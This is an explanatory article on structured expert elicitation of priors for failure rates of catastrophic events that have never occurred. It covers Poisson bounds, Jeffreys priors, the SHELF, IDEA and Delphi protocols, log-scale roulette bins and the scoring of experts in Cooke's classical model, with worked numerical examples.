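# Structured expert elicitation of priors for catastrophic technology failures that have never been observed

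## Why a failure that has never happened needs an elicited prior

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an unknown quantity as probabilities. Engineers and regulators use it when they need a number but lack adequate records to compute it. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the usual conditions for using it: the data are sparse or do not apply, the uncertainty is great, or the issue is too complex to model accurately. A catastrophic failure that has never occurred tends to meet all of these conditions. There are no past cases to count, but someone still has to decide whether to license the plant or release the software.

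Any estimate of the rate of a failure that has never happened depends on a prior, the probability distribution that someone assigns to the unknown rate before considering a given set of data. A small calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

### Rates, exposure and the Poisson model

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation during which failures could have occurred. Its unit depends on the technology, such as reactor-years, miles driven, or agent-hours for AI systems that work on their own. Ten plants running for two years and two plants running for ten years both give 20 system-years of exposure.

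The standard model for counts of rare events is the Poisson model. It assumes that failures arrive independently of one another and at a constant rate, written λ. Over an exposure T, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.1 a year, for instance, 20 system-years would pass without a failure about 14% of the time.

The assumptions do not always hold. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that makers of self-driving cars keep changing the software while the test miles accumulate, so a constant failure rate is at best a first approximation. A count of zero also covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewing evidence on the side effects of treatments, makes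 it routine to check how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

### Twenty years without a failure

If a hypothetical technology has run for 20 system-years without a catastrophic failure, a classical statistician can find a 95% upper bound on its failure rate λ by setting the probability of no failures, e^(−20λ), equal to 0.05. This gives λ = 3.0/20, or 0.15 per system-year. If the true rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For T system-years without a failure, the bound is about 3/T.

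In medicine, the same formula is called the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in the trials, which can paradoxically give an unobserved side effect a higher stated frequency than its true one. The bound of 0.15 a year can be misread in the same way. It is the limit of what a short record can rule out, not an estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

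A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior distribution for the failure rate and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the data. This means multiplying the prior density at each possible rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior distribution. Analysts who want to add as little outside knowledge as possible often use the Jeffreys prior, whose density for a Poisson rate λ is proportional to 1/√λ. With k failures in exposure T, the posterior mean is then (k + 0.5)/T, as if the analyst had seen an extra half a failure. For the invented technology, the mean is 0.5/20, or 0.025 a year.

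A mean doesn't show how wide a distribution is, so analysts usually report the 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. The rate has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. In the example, the Jeffreys posterior has a median near 0.011 a year, and its 95th percentile, near 0.096, is about a thousand times its 5th, near 0.0001.

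Now suppose the manufacturer says that the failure rate is one in a million a year.

| Summary of a clean record over T system-years | Value at T = 20 | Exposure needed to reach one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Classical 95% upper bound, 3/T | 0.15 a year | 3 million system-years |
| Jeffreys posterior mean, 0.5/T | 0.025 a year | 500,000 system-years |
| Jeffreys posterior 95th percentile, 1.92/T | 0.096 a year | 1.9 million system-years |

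None of these comes close to supporting the claim. The Jeffreys posterior puts a probability of only about 0.5% on a rate of one in a million or lower. But the record is also consistent with the claim. 20 system-years would pass without a failure 99.998% of the time at a rate of one in a million a year, and 98% of the time at one in a thousand. Someone who began with even odds between those two rates would end up giving the lower one a probability of 50.5%. So a person who believes the rate is one in a million after 20 failure-free system-years already believed that, or something close to it, before seeing the record.

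More testing can rarely supply the missing failure data. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure under a flight-control style requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is more than a million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

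Even after a long period without failures, the result can still depend heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive without a death before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the American figures they used. The classical answer is 275 million miles, found by setting 3/T equal to the human rate and solving for T. Zhao and colleagues then added the assessor's prior confidence that the cars are already a hundred times safer than people, and chose the least favourable prior consistent with it. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if that confidence is 90% and rises to 476 million if it is 10%, a sevenfold difference due entirely to the assessor's prior belief.

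An expert's prior for the invented technology's failure rate might have its 5th percentile at one in 100 million a year, its median at one in a million and its 95th percentile at one in 10,000. Twenty years without a failure would barely change these figures. If the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the mean is about one in 20,000, fifty times the median, because the small chance of a high rate dominates the average. The probability of a failure next year is roughly equal to the mean, so the expert's view of how high the rate could be matters more to a decision than the expert's best guess.

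### Where a prior could come from

There are four candidates: default priors, records of similar technologies, engineering models and experts.

Default priors such as Jeffreys's contain no information about the machine. After 20 years without a failure, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean rate of 0.025 a year for a reactor vessel or a coffee maker. Default priors also disagree with each other when the count is zero. For the same record, a flat prior gives a mean of 0.05, and the common prior proportional to 1/λ gives no valid posterior until a failure occurs. Semkow (2023) compared several defaults for zero counts, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, and preferred the maximum-entropy prior, which had the smallest bias and lowest risk of those he studied. That finding is useful for a radiation detector that registers nothing, but the choice among defaults hardly matters for a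 claim of one in a million after 20 years, because no default of this kind contains the information the claim requires.

Atwood (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describes methods that treat a device as one of a family of similar devices and use the family's failure records, where they exist. These methods often give more accurate posteriors than default priors do. They work well for a new make of pump but badly for a new kind of failure, because someone has to decide which technologies count as similar, and the resulting estimate may depend almost entirely on that decision. If the only outside information is an average failure rate, the analyst can use a prior that has this mean and is otherwise as uninformative as possible. Atwood presents this as a way to bring in engineering judgement, which raises the question of whose judgement supplied the mean.

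Engineering models break the failure into steps or components that do have records. A fault tree, for example, works backwards from the accident through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it, and the analyst adds and multiplies their probabilities. The method can produce very small probabilities from modest data, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to check. Two safety channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million demands only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for separately written versions of the same program. They concluded that experiments cannot justify it at the reliability levels in question, and they did not think the subjective arguments for it were strong enough either.

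Even a simple model can produce very different estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of published estimates for threats to humanity's survival, describes two assessments of the danger that influenza research might start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

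That leaves experts, who can weigh partial analogies and incomplete models against what they know of the design. They have never seen the failure either, so they have no track record at predicting it, and their stated uncertainty is often too narrow. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports studies in which ranges meant to hold the true value 95% of the time held it perhaps as little as 65% of the time. These are serious faults, but the other three sources also depend on expert judgement. Somebody chose the comparison class and drew the fault tree, usually without writing down how sure they were. The practical choice is therefore mostly between unexamined judgement and judgement elicited with care. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These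 included every source on the threat from artificial intelligence. Beard and colleagues also note that priors matter disproportionately in this field because there is so little evidence to correct them.

### What makes an elicitation structured

An analyst can obtain expert judgement by informally asking a few specialists for a number. In a structured elicitation, the analyst settles the procedure beforehand and leaves a record that outsiders can inspect.

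Elicitation begins with a defined question. If one expert takes "catastrophic failure" to mean any release of radiation and another takes it to mean a release that kills people, the average of their answers describes neither event. The way the question divides up the possibilities also affects the answers. O'Hagan recounts an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people for the probabilities of various reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories. The other saw only the first three and "All other problems", and gave the three named categories higher probabilities than the first group did. People underrate causes that the list does not spell out, which is a concern when asking about accidents that have not happened yet.

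The experts then need training, because few engineers routinely state percentiles. O'Hagan asked participants in one of his courses for the longest time that a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Some had to give a bound they were 95% sure of, and others had to give one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people think "very likely" and pay little attention to the exact percentage. Detailed written instructions were not an adequate substitute for training when the European Food Safety Authority first tried one elicitation method by email. The experts' answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

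The experts also give reasons, which the facilitator records. In the better protocols, the experts work from a shared dossier of evidence, which keeps recent or personal experience from displacing other evidence. A regulator who later doubts the prior can then see which study or argument influenced it.

Lastly, the analyst decides how to combine the experts' answers before seeing them. Otherwise, the analyst could choose the formula that gives the result they prefer. For example, if two experts give probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million, the ordinary average is about one in 2,000, while averaging the logarithms gives about one in 32,000.

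### Agreement and arithmetic

A study normally uses several experts but needs one distribution at the end. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) cite earlier findings that group priors are more informative and better calibrated than individual experts' priors. There are two broad ways to get a single distribution from several experts.

In mathematical aggregation, or pooling, each expert answers alone and a formula combines the distributions. The formula may weight everyone equally or give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. Because the experts do not meet, none of them can dominate the group, but they also cannot tell a colleague about a decisive piece of evidence he or she has overlooked. O'Hagan cites a result by French that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements at once.

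In behavioural aggregation, the experts meet, compare and debate their answers, and agree on a distribution as a group. This lets them share information, but junior people defer to senior ones, confident talkers have too much influence, and the search for consensus can produce a distribution that is too narrow. A trained facilitator can limit these effects but is unlikely to eliminate them.

After pooling, the final distribution represents nobody's belief in particular, and after a discussion it may be a compromise that no member of the group holds. No experiment has settled which approach is more accurate. A proper trial would randomly assign many genuine experts to different protocols, on many questions whose answers later became known, but such answers are seldom available for catastrophic failures. The best available comparisons favour weighting experts by performance over weighting them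 equally, but they test the forecasts on questions with known answers, not on the quantities the studies set out to estimate.

Many protocols combine exchange among experts with pooling of their estimates. Delphi methods circulate anonymous answers between rounds and pool the answers from the last round, and the IDEA protocol adds a facilitated discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues identify five protocols for healthcare decisions alone.

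### Where the methods came from

Much of this practice grew out of reactor safety. Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 documented the steps of its expert elicitation for scientific review, which revealed how widely the experts disagreed. Later American reactor studies responded to criticism of such exercises by adopting explicit principles. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, wrote that analysts should choose experts for diversity of opinion, train them against known biases, and document the findings completely. Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* presented the classical model, which weights experts by their scores on seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, is a behavioural method, which combines experts' judgements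 through group discussion. By 2014 the European Food Safety Authority was recommending Cooke's protocol, a Sheffield protocol and a version of Delphi side by side.

For a failure with no record, the analyst first defines the event and its unit of exposure, then runs the expert panel. This involves finding seed questions, scoring the experts on them, and combining their answers to the target question, whose answer nobody knows, into a single prior. The analyst then updates that prior with the operating record, whether it contains no failures, one failure or several lesser incidents. The result also needs a check for manipulation before anyone relies on it, because the people who know a technology best often have a stake in the number.

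## Defining the failure and running the panel with SHELF or IDEA

The definition of a catastrophic failure should be precise enough that people reading an accident report years later would agree on whether the event had occurred. It should also specify a unit of exposure, a time span and the system's operating conditions. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) adds that the quantity should be observable in principle, and that the question should use language and units the experts know from their work.

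Nobody can observe a failure rate directly, but an analyst can turn it into a count. For the invented technology that ran for 20 system-years without a failure, the question might be:

> Suppose that one million systems of the present design each run for one year between 2027 and 2036, under the present maintenance rules. In how many of those system-years would a release of toxic gas kill ten or more people outside the site within 30 days?

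Before the panel meets, the analyst can test this wording on a few made-up accidents, such as a release caused by a saboteur or a panicked evacuation that kills people the gas never reached. If two colleagues disagree about whether either case counts as the failure, the definition needs another clause.

Questions that look clear to the people who wrote them can still confuse experts. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) describes a panel that estimated how many aircraft of a new type the Australian Department of Defence would lose in service. Some questions asked for ratios, and experts seem to have been unsure which quantity to compare with which. Another question had two equally valid readings, so the organisers split it in two. Experts also suggested asking for losses per 100,000 flying hours, a more natural unit in aviation than the one in the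 questionnaire. EFSA recommends a dry run with one or a few experts, which would probably have caught some of these problems.

Experts also need to know which uncertainty their range should express. One expert might give a wide range because some plants are better run than others, and another because nobody knows the average failure rate for the whole fleet. The question above concerns a million systems, so differences between plants average out, and the range should reflect only uncertainty about that average rate.

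### Asking for the rate or for its parts

The analyst can ask for the rate directly or split it into the frequency of an initiating event and the probabilities that each safeguard then fails. With two safeguards, A and B, the rate is

rate = f × P(A fails | initiating event) × P(B fails | initiating event, and A has failed)

where f is the frequency of the initiating event and the bar means "given".

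Splitting a quantity into parts helps when there is better evidence for the parts than for the whole. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a British health project that needed an estimate of the number of long-term illnesses among people over 85 in 2035. He treated it as the product of the current rate, the change in that rate by 2035 and the future population. Good data existed for the current rate and the population, so his five experts had to judge only the change. American nuclear regulators had experts split the frequency of pipe breaks in a similar way, and the French nonprofit SaferAI builds its models of AI risk from chains of steps.

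EFSA advises analysts to stop splitting a question once the smaller parts would have less evidence or expertise behind them than the larger one. In its worked example, a hypothetical panel on bacteria in imported food declines to break the question into growth rates, journey times and transport conditions because there is too little evidence on each. Asking about the failure directly is also safer when nobody can list all the routes to it, because a sum over the listed routes omits the others and experts tend to underrate whatever a list leaves out. If time allows, the panel can answer both ways and try to explain any large gap between the results.

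The most dangerous mistake in splitting a rate is treating dependent steps as independent. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, and each safeguard on its own fails once in a thousand demands. Multiplying the three numbers gives one catastrophe in ten million years. But if safeguard A usually fails because of flooding, and the water often reaches safeguard B too, then B might fail one time in ten when A has already failed. The rate is then one catastrophe in 100,000 years, a hundred times higher. The experts therefore have to judge how often B would fail when the cooling and A have both failed, and the question should describe that situation.

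An expert's uncertainties about the parts can also be dependent. O'Hagan defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning the value of one would not change the expert's beliefs about the other. Suppose an expert gives safeguards A and B each a median failure probability of one in a thousand, with 5th and 95th percentiles of one in 10,000 and one in 100. The same crew maintains both, so if A proves worse than expected, B probably is too. This shared uncertainty matters even if the safeguards fail independently at any given standard of maintenance. With bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the mean probability that both fail is about seven in a million if the analyst treats the two uncertainties as independent, and about 50 in a million if they move together exactly. The median is one in a million in both cases, so the error would not show in a summary that reports only medians.

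An analyst can elicit the dependence between two quantities by asking experts for the median of one given several values of the other. Version 4 of SHELF includes templates for an "extension method" that works this way. These judgements are hard, and O'Hagan reports that there is essentially no research on which ones experts make reliably. It is often easier to redefine the quantities, for example by asking how often the two safeguards fail together.

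### A SHELF workshop

The Sheffield framework consists of forms that take a facilitator through a fixed sequence of steps, with supporting slides and software. The software is still under development, and *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (Oakley, 2026) lists a release from April 2026.

O'Hagan recommends about four to eight experts and advises against inviting anyone whose views are too firm for them to listen or who will naturally defer to another member. Specialists who know only one part of the problem can attend as advisers without giving estimates. The organisers send a draft evidence dossier to the experts, who add anything it lacks, and the facilitator goes through the final version at the start of the workshop. The experts then declare any interest in the result and practise on a harmless quantity, such as the area of the Mediterranean. One form lists everybody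 by name, and another records each expert's judgements under a letter so that readers can see them without knowing who gave them.

Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range for the unknown quantity, wide enough that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside it. To test the range, the facilitator asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow.

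In SHELF, experts give the range first because people tend to stay too close to the first number they consider. O'Hagan demonstrated this by asking about 180 people on his courses for the probability that there were more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that there were more than 8 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. An expert who starts with a best guess may likewise give too narrow a range. Starting with both extremes gives the expert two opposing anchors.

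In the quartile method, the experts next choose a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below. They then choose a lower and an upper quartile, which split each half in two to give four equally likely ranges. The facilitator can ask whether an expert would rather bet on one of these ranges than another. If so, the numbers need adjusting. The tertile method uses three equally likely ranges instead.

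The software then fits a standard curve to each expert's numbers, and the panel sees all the curves and discusses why they differ. On EFSA's hypothetical food panel, four experts estimate how many bacteria a gram of food will contain after a journey through Europe if it contained 100 at the border. Their private medians range from 100 to 500. In the discussion, one expert realises that most journeys lack the controlled conditions he or she had assumed. Two others lower their upper quartiles after hearing from an adviser. The group settles on quartiles of 100, 275 and 950.

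The facilitator fits a curve to the group's numbers and tells the group what the curve implies. Most standard curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they cannot match three judgements exactly. The food panel's first curve has an upper quartile of 840, which the experts think understates the risk of heavy contamination. They raise the median to 330, and the new curve has an upper quartile of 900 and gives a 10% chance of more than 2,330 bacteria.

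With a rare failure, this feedback should concentrate on the highest rates, because quartiles barely constrain them. Suppose a prior is again a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one in a million and a 95th percentile of one in 10,000. A fatter-tailed Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom can have exactly the same quartiles but a 95th percentile of about one in 3,000. If an expert gave only quartiles, the facilitator has to ask which 95th percentile is closer to the expert's judgment.

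### The rational impartial observer

A discussion rarely brings experts to the same opinion, so SHELF facilitators ask them what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing the debate. RIO would give more weight to the more persuasive arguments but would not side entirely with any one expert. For *Dietary reference values for sodium*, EFSA likewise asked its panel for the reasonable judgement of an impartial expert.

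This gives the final distribution a clear meaning and lets an expert accept the group's result without giving up a personal view. O'Hagan reports that his panels have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution, which shows that the device is practical, though people can also agree on a poor estimate. If the experts cannot agree, EFSA has the facilitator elicit a separate distribution from each faction.

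The facilitator can use the private judgements to check for false agreement. EFSA suggests calculating an equally weighted average of the original distributions, but not showing it to the experts in case it influences them. If the group's distribution is much narrower than this average, the discussion should have supplied a reason. In O'Hagan's health project, the group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4% in the illness rate, although only one of the five experts had privately given less than 0.25. The experts had reasons for this, but the written record omitted them, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the result was defensible.

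### The roulette method for a one-in-a-million rate

In SHELF's roulette method, the expert distributes chips among bins that cover the plausible range. Each bin's probability is its share of the chips, according to RDocumentation's *roulette* page. The default grid has ten bins of equal width.

Equal bins on a linear scale can't distinguish between very small rates. If the plausible range runs from one in ten billion a year to one in 100, the lowest of ten bins covers everything up to about one in a thousand. An expert who is sure the rate is below one in a thousand would put every chip in that bin, whether they thought it was one in 2,000 or one in a billion. EFSA warns that inexperienced experts tend to place the median halfway between their limits, which here would be one in 200, whereas the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is one in a million.

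The analyst should therefore make each bin one order of magnitude wide and enter the logarithm of the rate in the software. An expert with 20 chips, each worth 5%, might place them like this (10⁻⁶ is one in a million):

| Failures per system-year | Chips | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 15% | 20% |
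| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 30% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 30% | 80% |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 15% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The software fits a curve to the running totals. A bell curve centred on 10⁻⁶ with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude fits well. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are close to 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, almost the same as those of the expert's prior described earlier for this technology.

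The mean is much more sensitive than the median to the placement of a single chip. If each chip's probability is spread evenly across its bin on the logarithmic scale, the mean rate is about one in 37,000 a year, and the single chip in the 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ bin accounts for almost three-quarters of it. Moving one chip from the 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ bin into the top bin would raise the mean to about one in 4,500 without changing the median.

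Another problem is that some 60% of the fitted curve's mean of about one in 22,000 comes from rates above 10⁻³. The expert placed no chips there, and the curve gives those rates a probability of only 0.6%. The facilitator needs to find out whether the empty bins mean "impossible" or just "less than one chip". By default, the older version of the software that RDocumentation describes treats the probability above the highest occupied bin as zero, but an option removes that constraint. For a catastrophic failure, it would be better to give the expert more chips or ask separately about the highest rates.

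Roulette is easy to use, but O'Hagan warns that experts may arrange the chips into a pleasing shape without thinking about the probabilities, and that they tend to spread them too evenly. In another of his classroom exercises, people estimated how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for fewer than 60 medals gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw it split in two gave the halves a total of 0.104. The sample was small, but the result suggests that extra bins for high failure rates could attract extra chips. The SHELF guidance favors quartiles or tertiles over roulette, and these also work with logarithms.

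Percentiles alone don't solve the problem. To give the 95th percentile of a tiny failure rate, an expert has to judge a one-in-20 chance about something that might happen once in a million years, and people have trouble distinguishing 95% from "almost sure" even for a taxi ride. Verbal labels don't solve it either. *Quantifying intra organisational risks* (Anderson et al., 2014) found that the descriptions attached to a scale affected the failure probabilities that engineers at a power company gave. A contributor to the online discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suspects that people often say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001%, because they so rarely think about events that unlikely. This is a conjecture, but an error of that size would be invisible on an ordinary scale.

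### IDEA and its four-part question

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first investigate the question and give private estimates. They then compare their estimates and discuss the differences with a facilitator, but they don't have to reach agreement. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the analyst averages these, usually with equal weights.

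For each quantity, an IDEA expert usually answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The fourth answer lets experts choose a range that feels natural and then attach a probability to it. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that this reduced overconfidence in earlier tests, compared with asking for fixed percentiles. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same confidence level, normally 90%. If an expert gives a best estimate of 10 and a range of 6 to 18 with 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, giving a range of 4 to 22.

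This arithmetic can fail for probabilities near zero. If an expert gives a best estimate of one in a million and a range from one in ten million to one in 100,000, with 60% confidence, the lower limit becomes negative. On a logarithmic scale, the same stretching gives a range from about one in 30 million to one in 30,000. The analyst should choose the scale before the experts answer, because the choice changes the result.

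To get a usable prior, the analyst also has to turn each expert's three numbers into a probability distribution, for example by treating them as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and then average the distributions. Averaging the numbers instead can produce a range centred on values that both experts think unlikely. If one expert's 90% range is 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ and another's is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, averaging the ends on a logarithmic scale gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

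### What discussion and averaging improved

The Australian aircraft study by Hemming and colleagues is useful because it measured how well the experts did. Its organisers invited 113 people, of whom 23 agreed and 20 finished. They answered 17 questions about losses of the new aircraft and 15 seed questions. They first filled in an emailed spreadsheet, then attended one of two two-day workshops, where they discussed each question and revised their estimates.

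Eleven of the 20 experts had looked up or already knew at least one of the sources for the seed questions, so the performance analysis covers only the other nine. It also covers only 14 seed questions, because two of the original 15 turned out to be the same.

The typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer for five of the 14 questions, or 36%. Neither years of experience nor experts' ratings of their own expertise predicted who would do better, although the best performer did not report either.

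Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights helped far more than anything else the organisers did. Before any discussion, the averaged 90% ranges contained 13 of the 14 true answers (93%). They were about twice as wide as the typical expert's ranges, so part of the gain came from expressing more uncertainty.

Discussion helped the individual experts more than it helped their average. Eight of the nine gave ranges that held more true answers the second time, usually two or three more, and seven improved their best estimates. But six still failed the study's test of statistical accuracy. The average hardly changed, since its ranges already held 13 true answers. The workshops also produced a list of more than 200 factors that might affect aircraft losses.

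Nine experts and 14 questions make a small sample. No comparison group revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from a second look. The seed questions also concerned quantities such as rainfall and past equipment failures, not rates of one in a million. Experts get no feedback on rates that small, so there is little reason to expect them to be less overconfident there.

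### Choosing a protocol

EFSA's version of Delphi is a third option, in which the experts never meet. They answer SHELF's range, median and quartile questions in a questionnaire over a fixed number of rounds, and they see one another's anonymous answers and the reasons for them.

| Protocol | Suits | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | A few important quantities, with evidence scattered among the experts | A workshop of a day or more and a skilled facilitator | Dominant voices, and agreement that hides doubt |
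| IDEA | More quantities, or experts who are unlikely to agree | Two rounds of estimates with a discussion between them | Simple averages give no full distribution |
| EFSA's Delphi | Large or widely dispersed panels | Little of each expert's time, but several questionnaires | Misunderstandings, dropouts and limited exchange |

EFSA judges that these methods place broadly similar overall demands on its own resources, though Delphi takes more staff time and SHELF has higher meeting costs. The number of quantities matters more when choosing between them. EFSA's hypothetical SHELF panel needs a day and a half for one quantity, whereas the Australian panel dealt with about 30 questions in two days, after its members had answered them all by email.

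Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF for cases with little evidence, because experts can draw on one another's knowledge, but they warn that seeking consensus can hide disagreement. That makes SHELF less suitable when the purpose is to decide whether to commission more research. Both points apply to the rate of a catastrophic failure that has never happened, where one dissenting expert's view of the worst case can determine the mean. A sensible compromise is to hold a SHELF workshop but publish the experts' private distributions beside RIO's. If the panel has to judge many quantities, it can deal with the most important ones in the workshop and the rest by a Delphi questionnaire afterwards. O'Hagan's health project used a questionnaire in this way for its alternative scenarios, so the experts were already properly trained when they filled it in.

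Neither SHELF nor the basic form of IDEA tests whether the experts' ranges are reliable. EFSA noted in 2014 that there was no published evidence on how well the Sheffield method performs, partly because it uses no seed questions. The Australian organisers discovered that their experts were overconfident only because they had added seed questions. A SHELF panel on a catastrophic failure rate could be just as overconfident without its completed forms showing it.

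## Scoring experts with Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model uses seed questions to test whether an expert's ranges can be trusted, and turns the result into a weight. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and checks how well the true answers fit it. To earn a high weight, an expert must give ranges that contain the truth about as often as they should (statistical accuracy) and that are narrow (information).

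In the original version, the analyst interviews each expert separately, although workshops and video calls are now common. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used seed questions and reports that most of the studies took one to three person-months.

### Statistical accuracy

For each question, an expert normally states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which the expert has in effect assigned the probabilities

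p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Suppose a seed question asks how many pump failures a chemical company recorded last year, and an expert answers 20, 50 and 120. If the true number is 70, it falls in the third range, between 50 and 120.

The analyst does this for all M seed questions and works out the share of true answers in each range, written s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The next step is to measure how far s is from p:

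I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This quantity, called the relative information or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when s equals p and grows as they move apart. A range that contains no true answers adds zero to the sum.

If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent, 2M·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the value the expert obtained.

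Take an expert with ten seeds, of which one true answer falls below the 5th percentile, four fall on each side of the median within the 90% range, and one falls above the 95th percentile. Then s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), and

I(s, p) = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444

Multiplying by 2M, or 20, gives 0.89. The score is 0.83, which is the probability that a chi-square variable would be 0.89 or larger, not the share of questions the expert got right. The approximation is rough with only ten seeds, because no split of ten answers gives a statistic below 0.89, so even a perfectly calibrated expert cannot score above 0.83.

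| True answers in the four ranges | 2M·I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 3, 3, 0 | 11.77 | 0.008 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The expert in the bottom row gave 90% ranges that missed six of the ten true answers. For this expert, I(s, p) = 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751, so the statistic is 15.01 and the score is 0.0018. Hanea and Nane (2021) use the same example in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* and put the score at "order 10⁻²", but their formula gives 0.0018.

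The best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83. A score of 1 requires s to equal p exactly, which is possible only when the number of seeds is a multiple of 20. Ten seeds also reveal little about whether an expert's ranges are too wide. In the second row, the expert's ranges contain all ten true values and the score is still 0.55, because a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would also contain all ten about 35% of the time.

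### Information

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat background distribution. If experts were scored only on accuracy, they could protect themselves by giving very wide ranges.

The analyst first needs an interval over which the background is flat. For each question, let L be the lowest value that any expert gave and U the highest, extended if necessary to include the true answer to a seed question. The "intrinsic range" adds a margin at both ends, usually 10%:

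L* = L − 0.1 × (U − L) and U* = U + 0.1 × (U − L)

The expert's three percentiles cut this interval into four pieces. The analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly within each piece and compares it with r, the share of the interval that the piece covers:

Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The expert's overall information score is the average over the questions. Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage with an intrinsic range of 0 to 100. Percentile values of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Values of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, although their range is three times as wide, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

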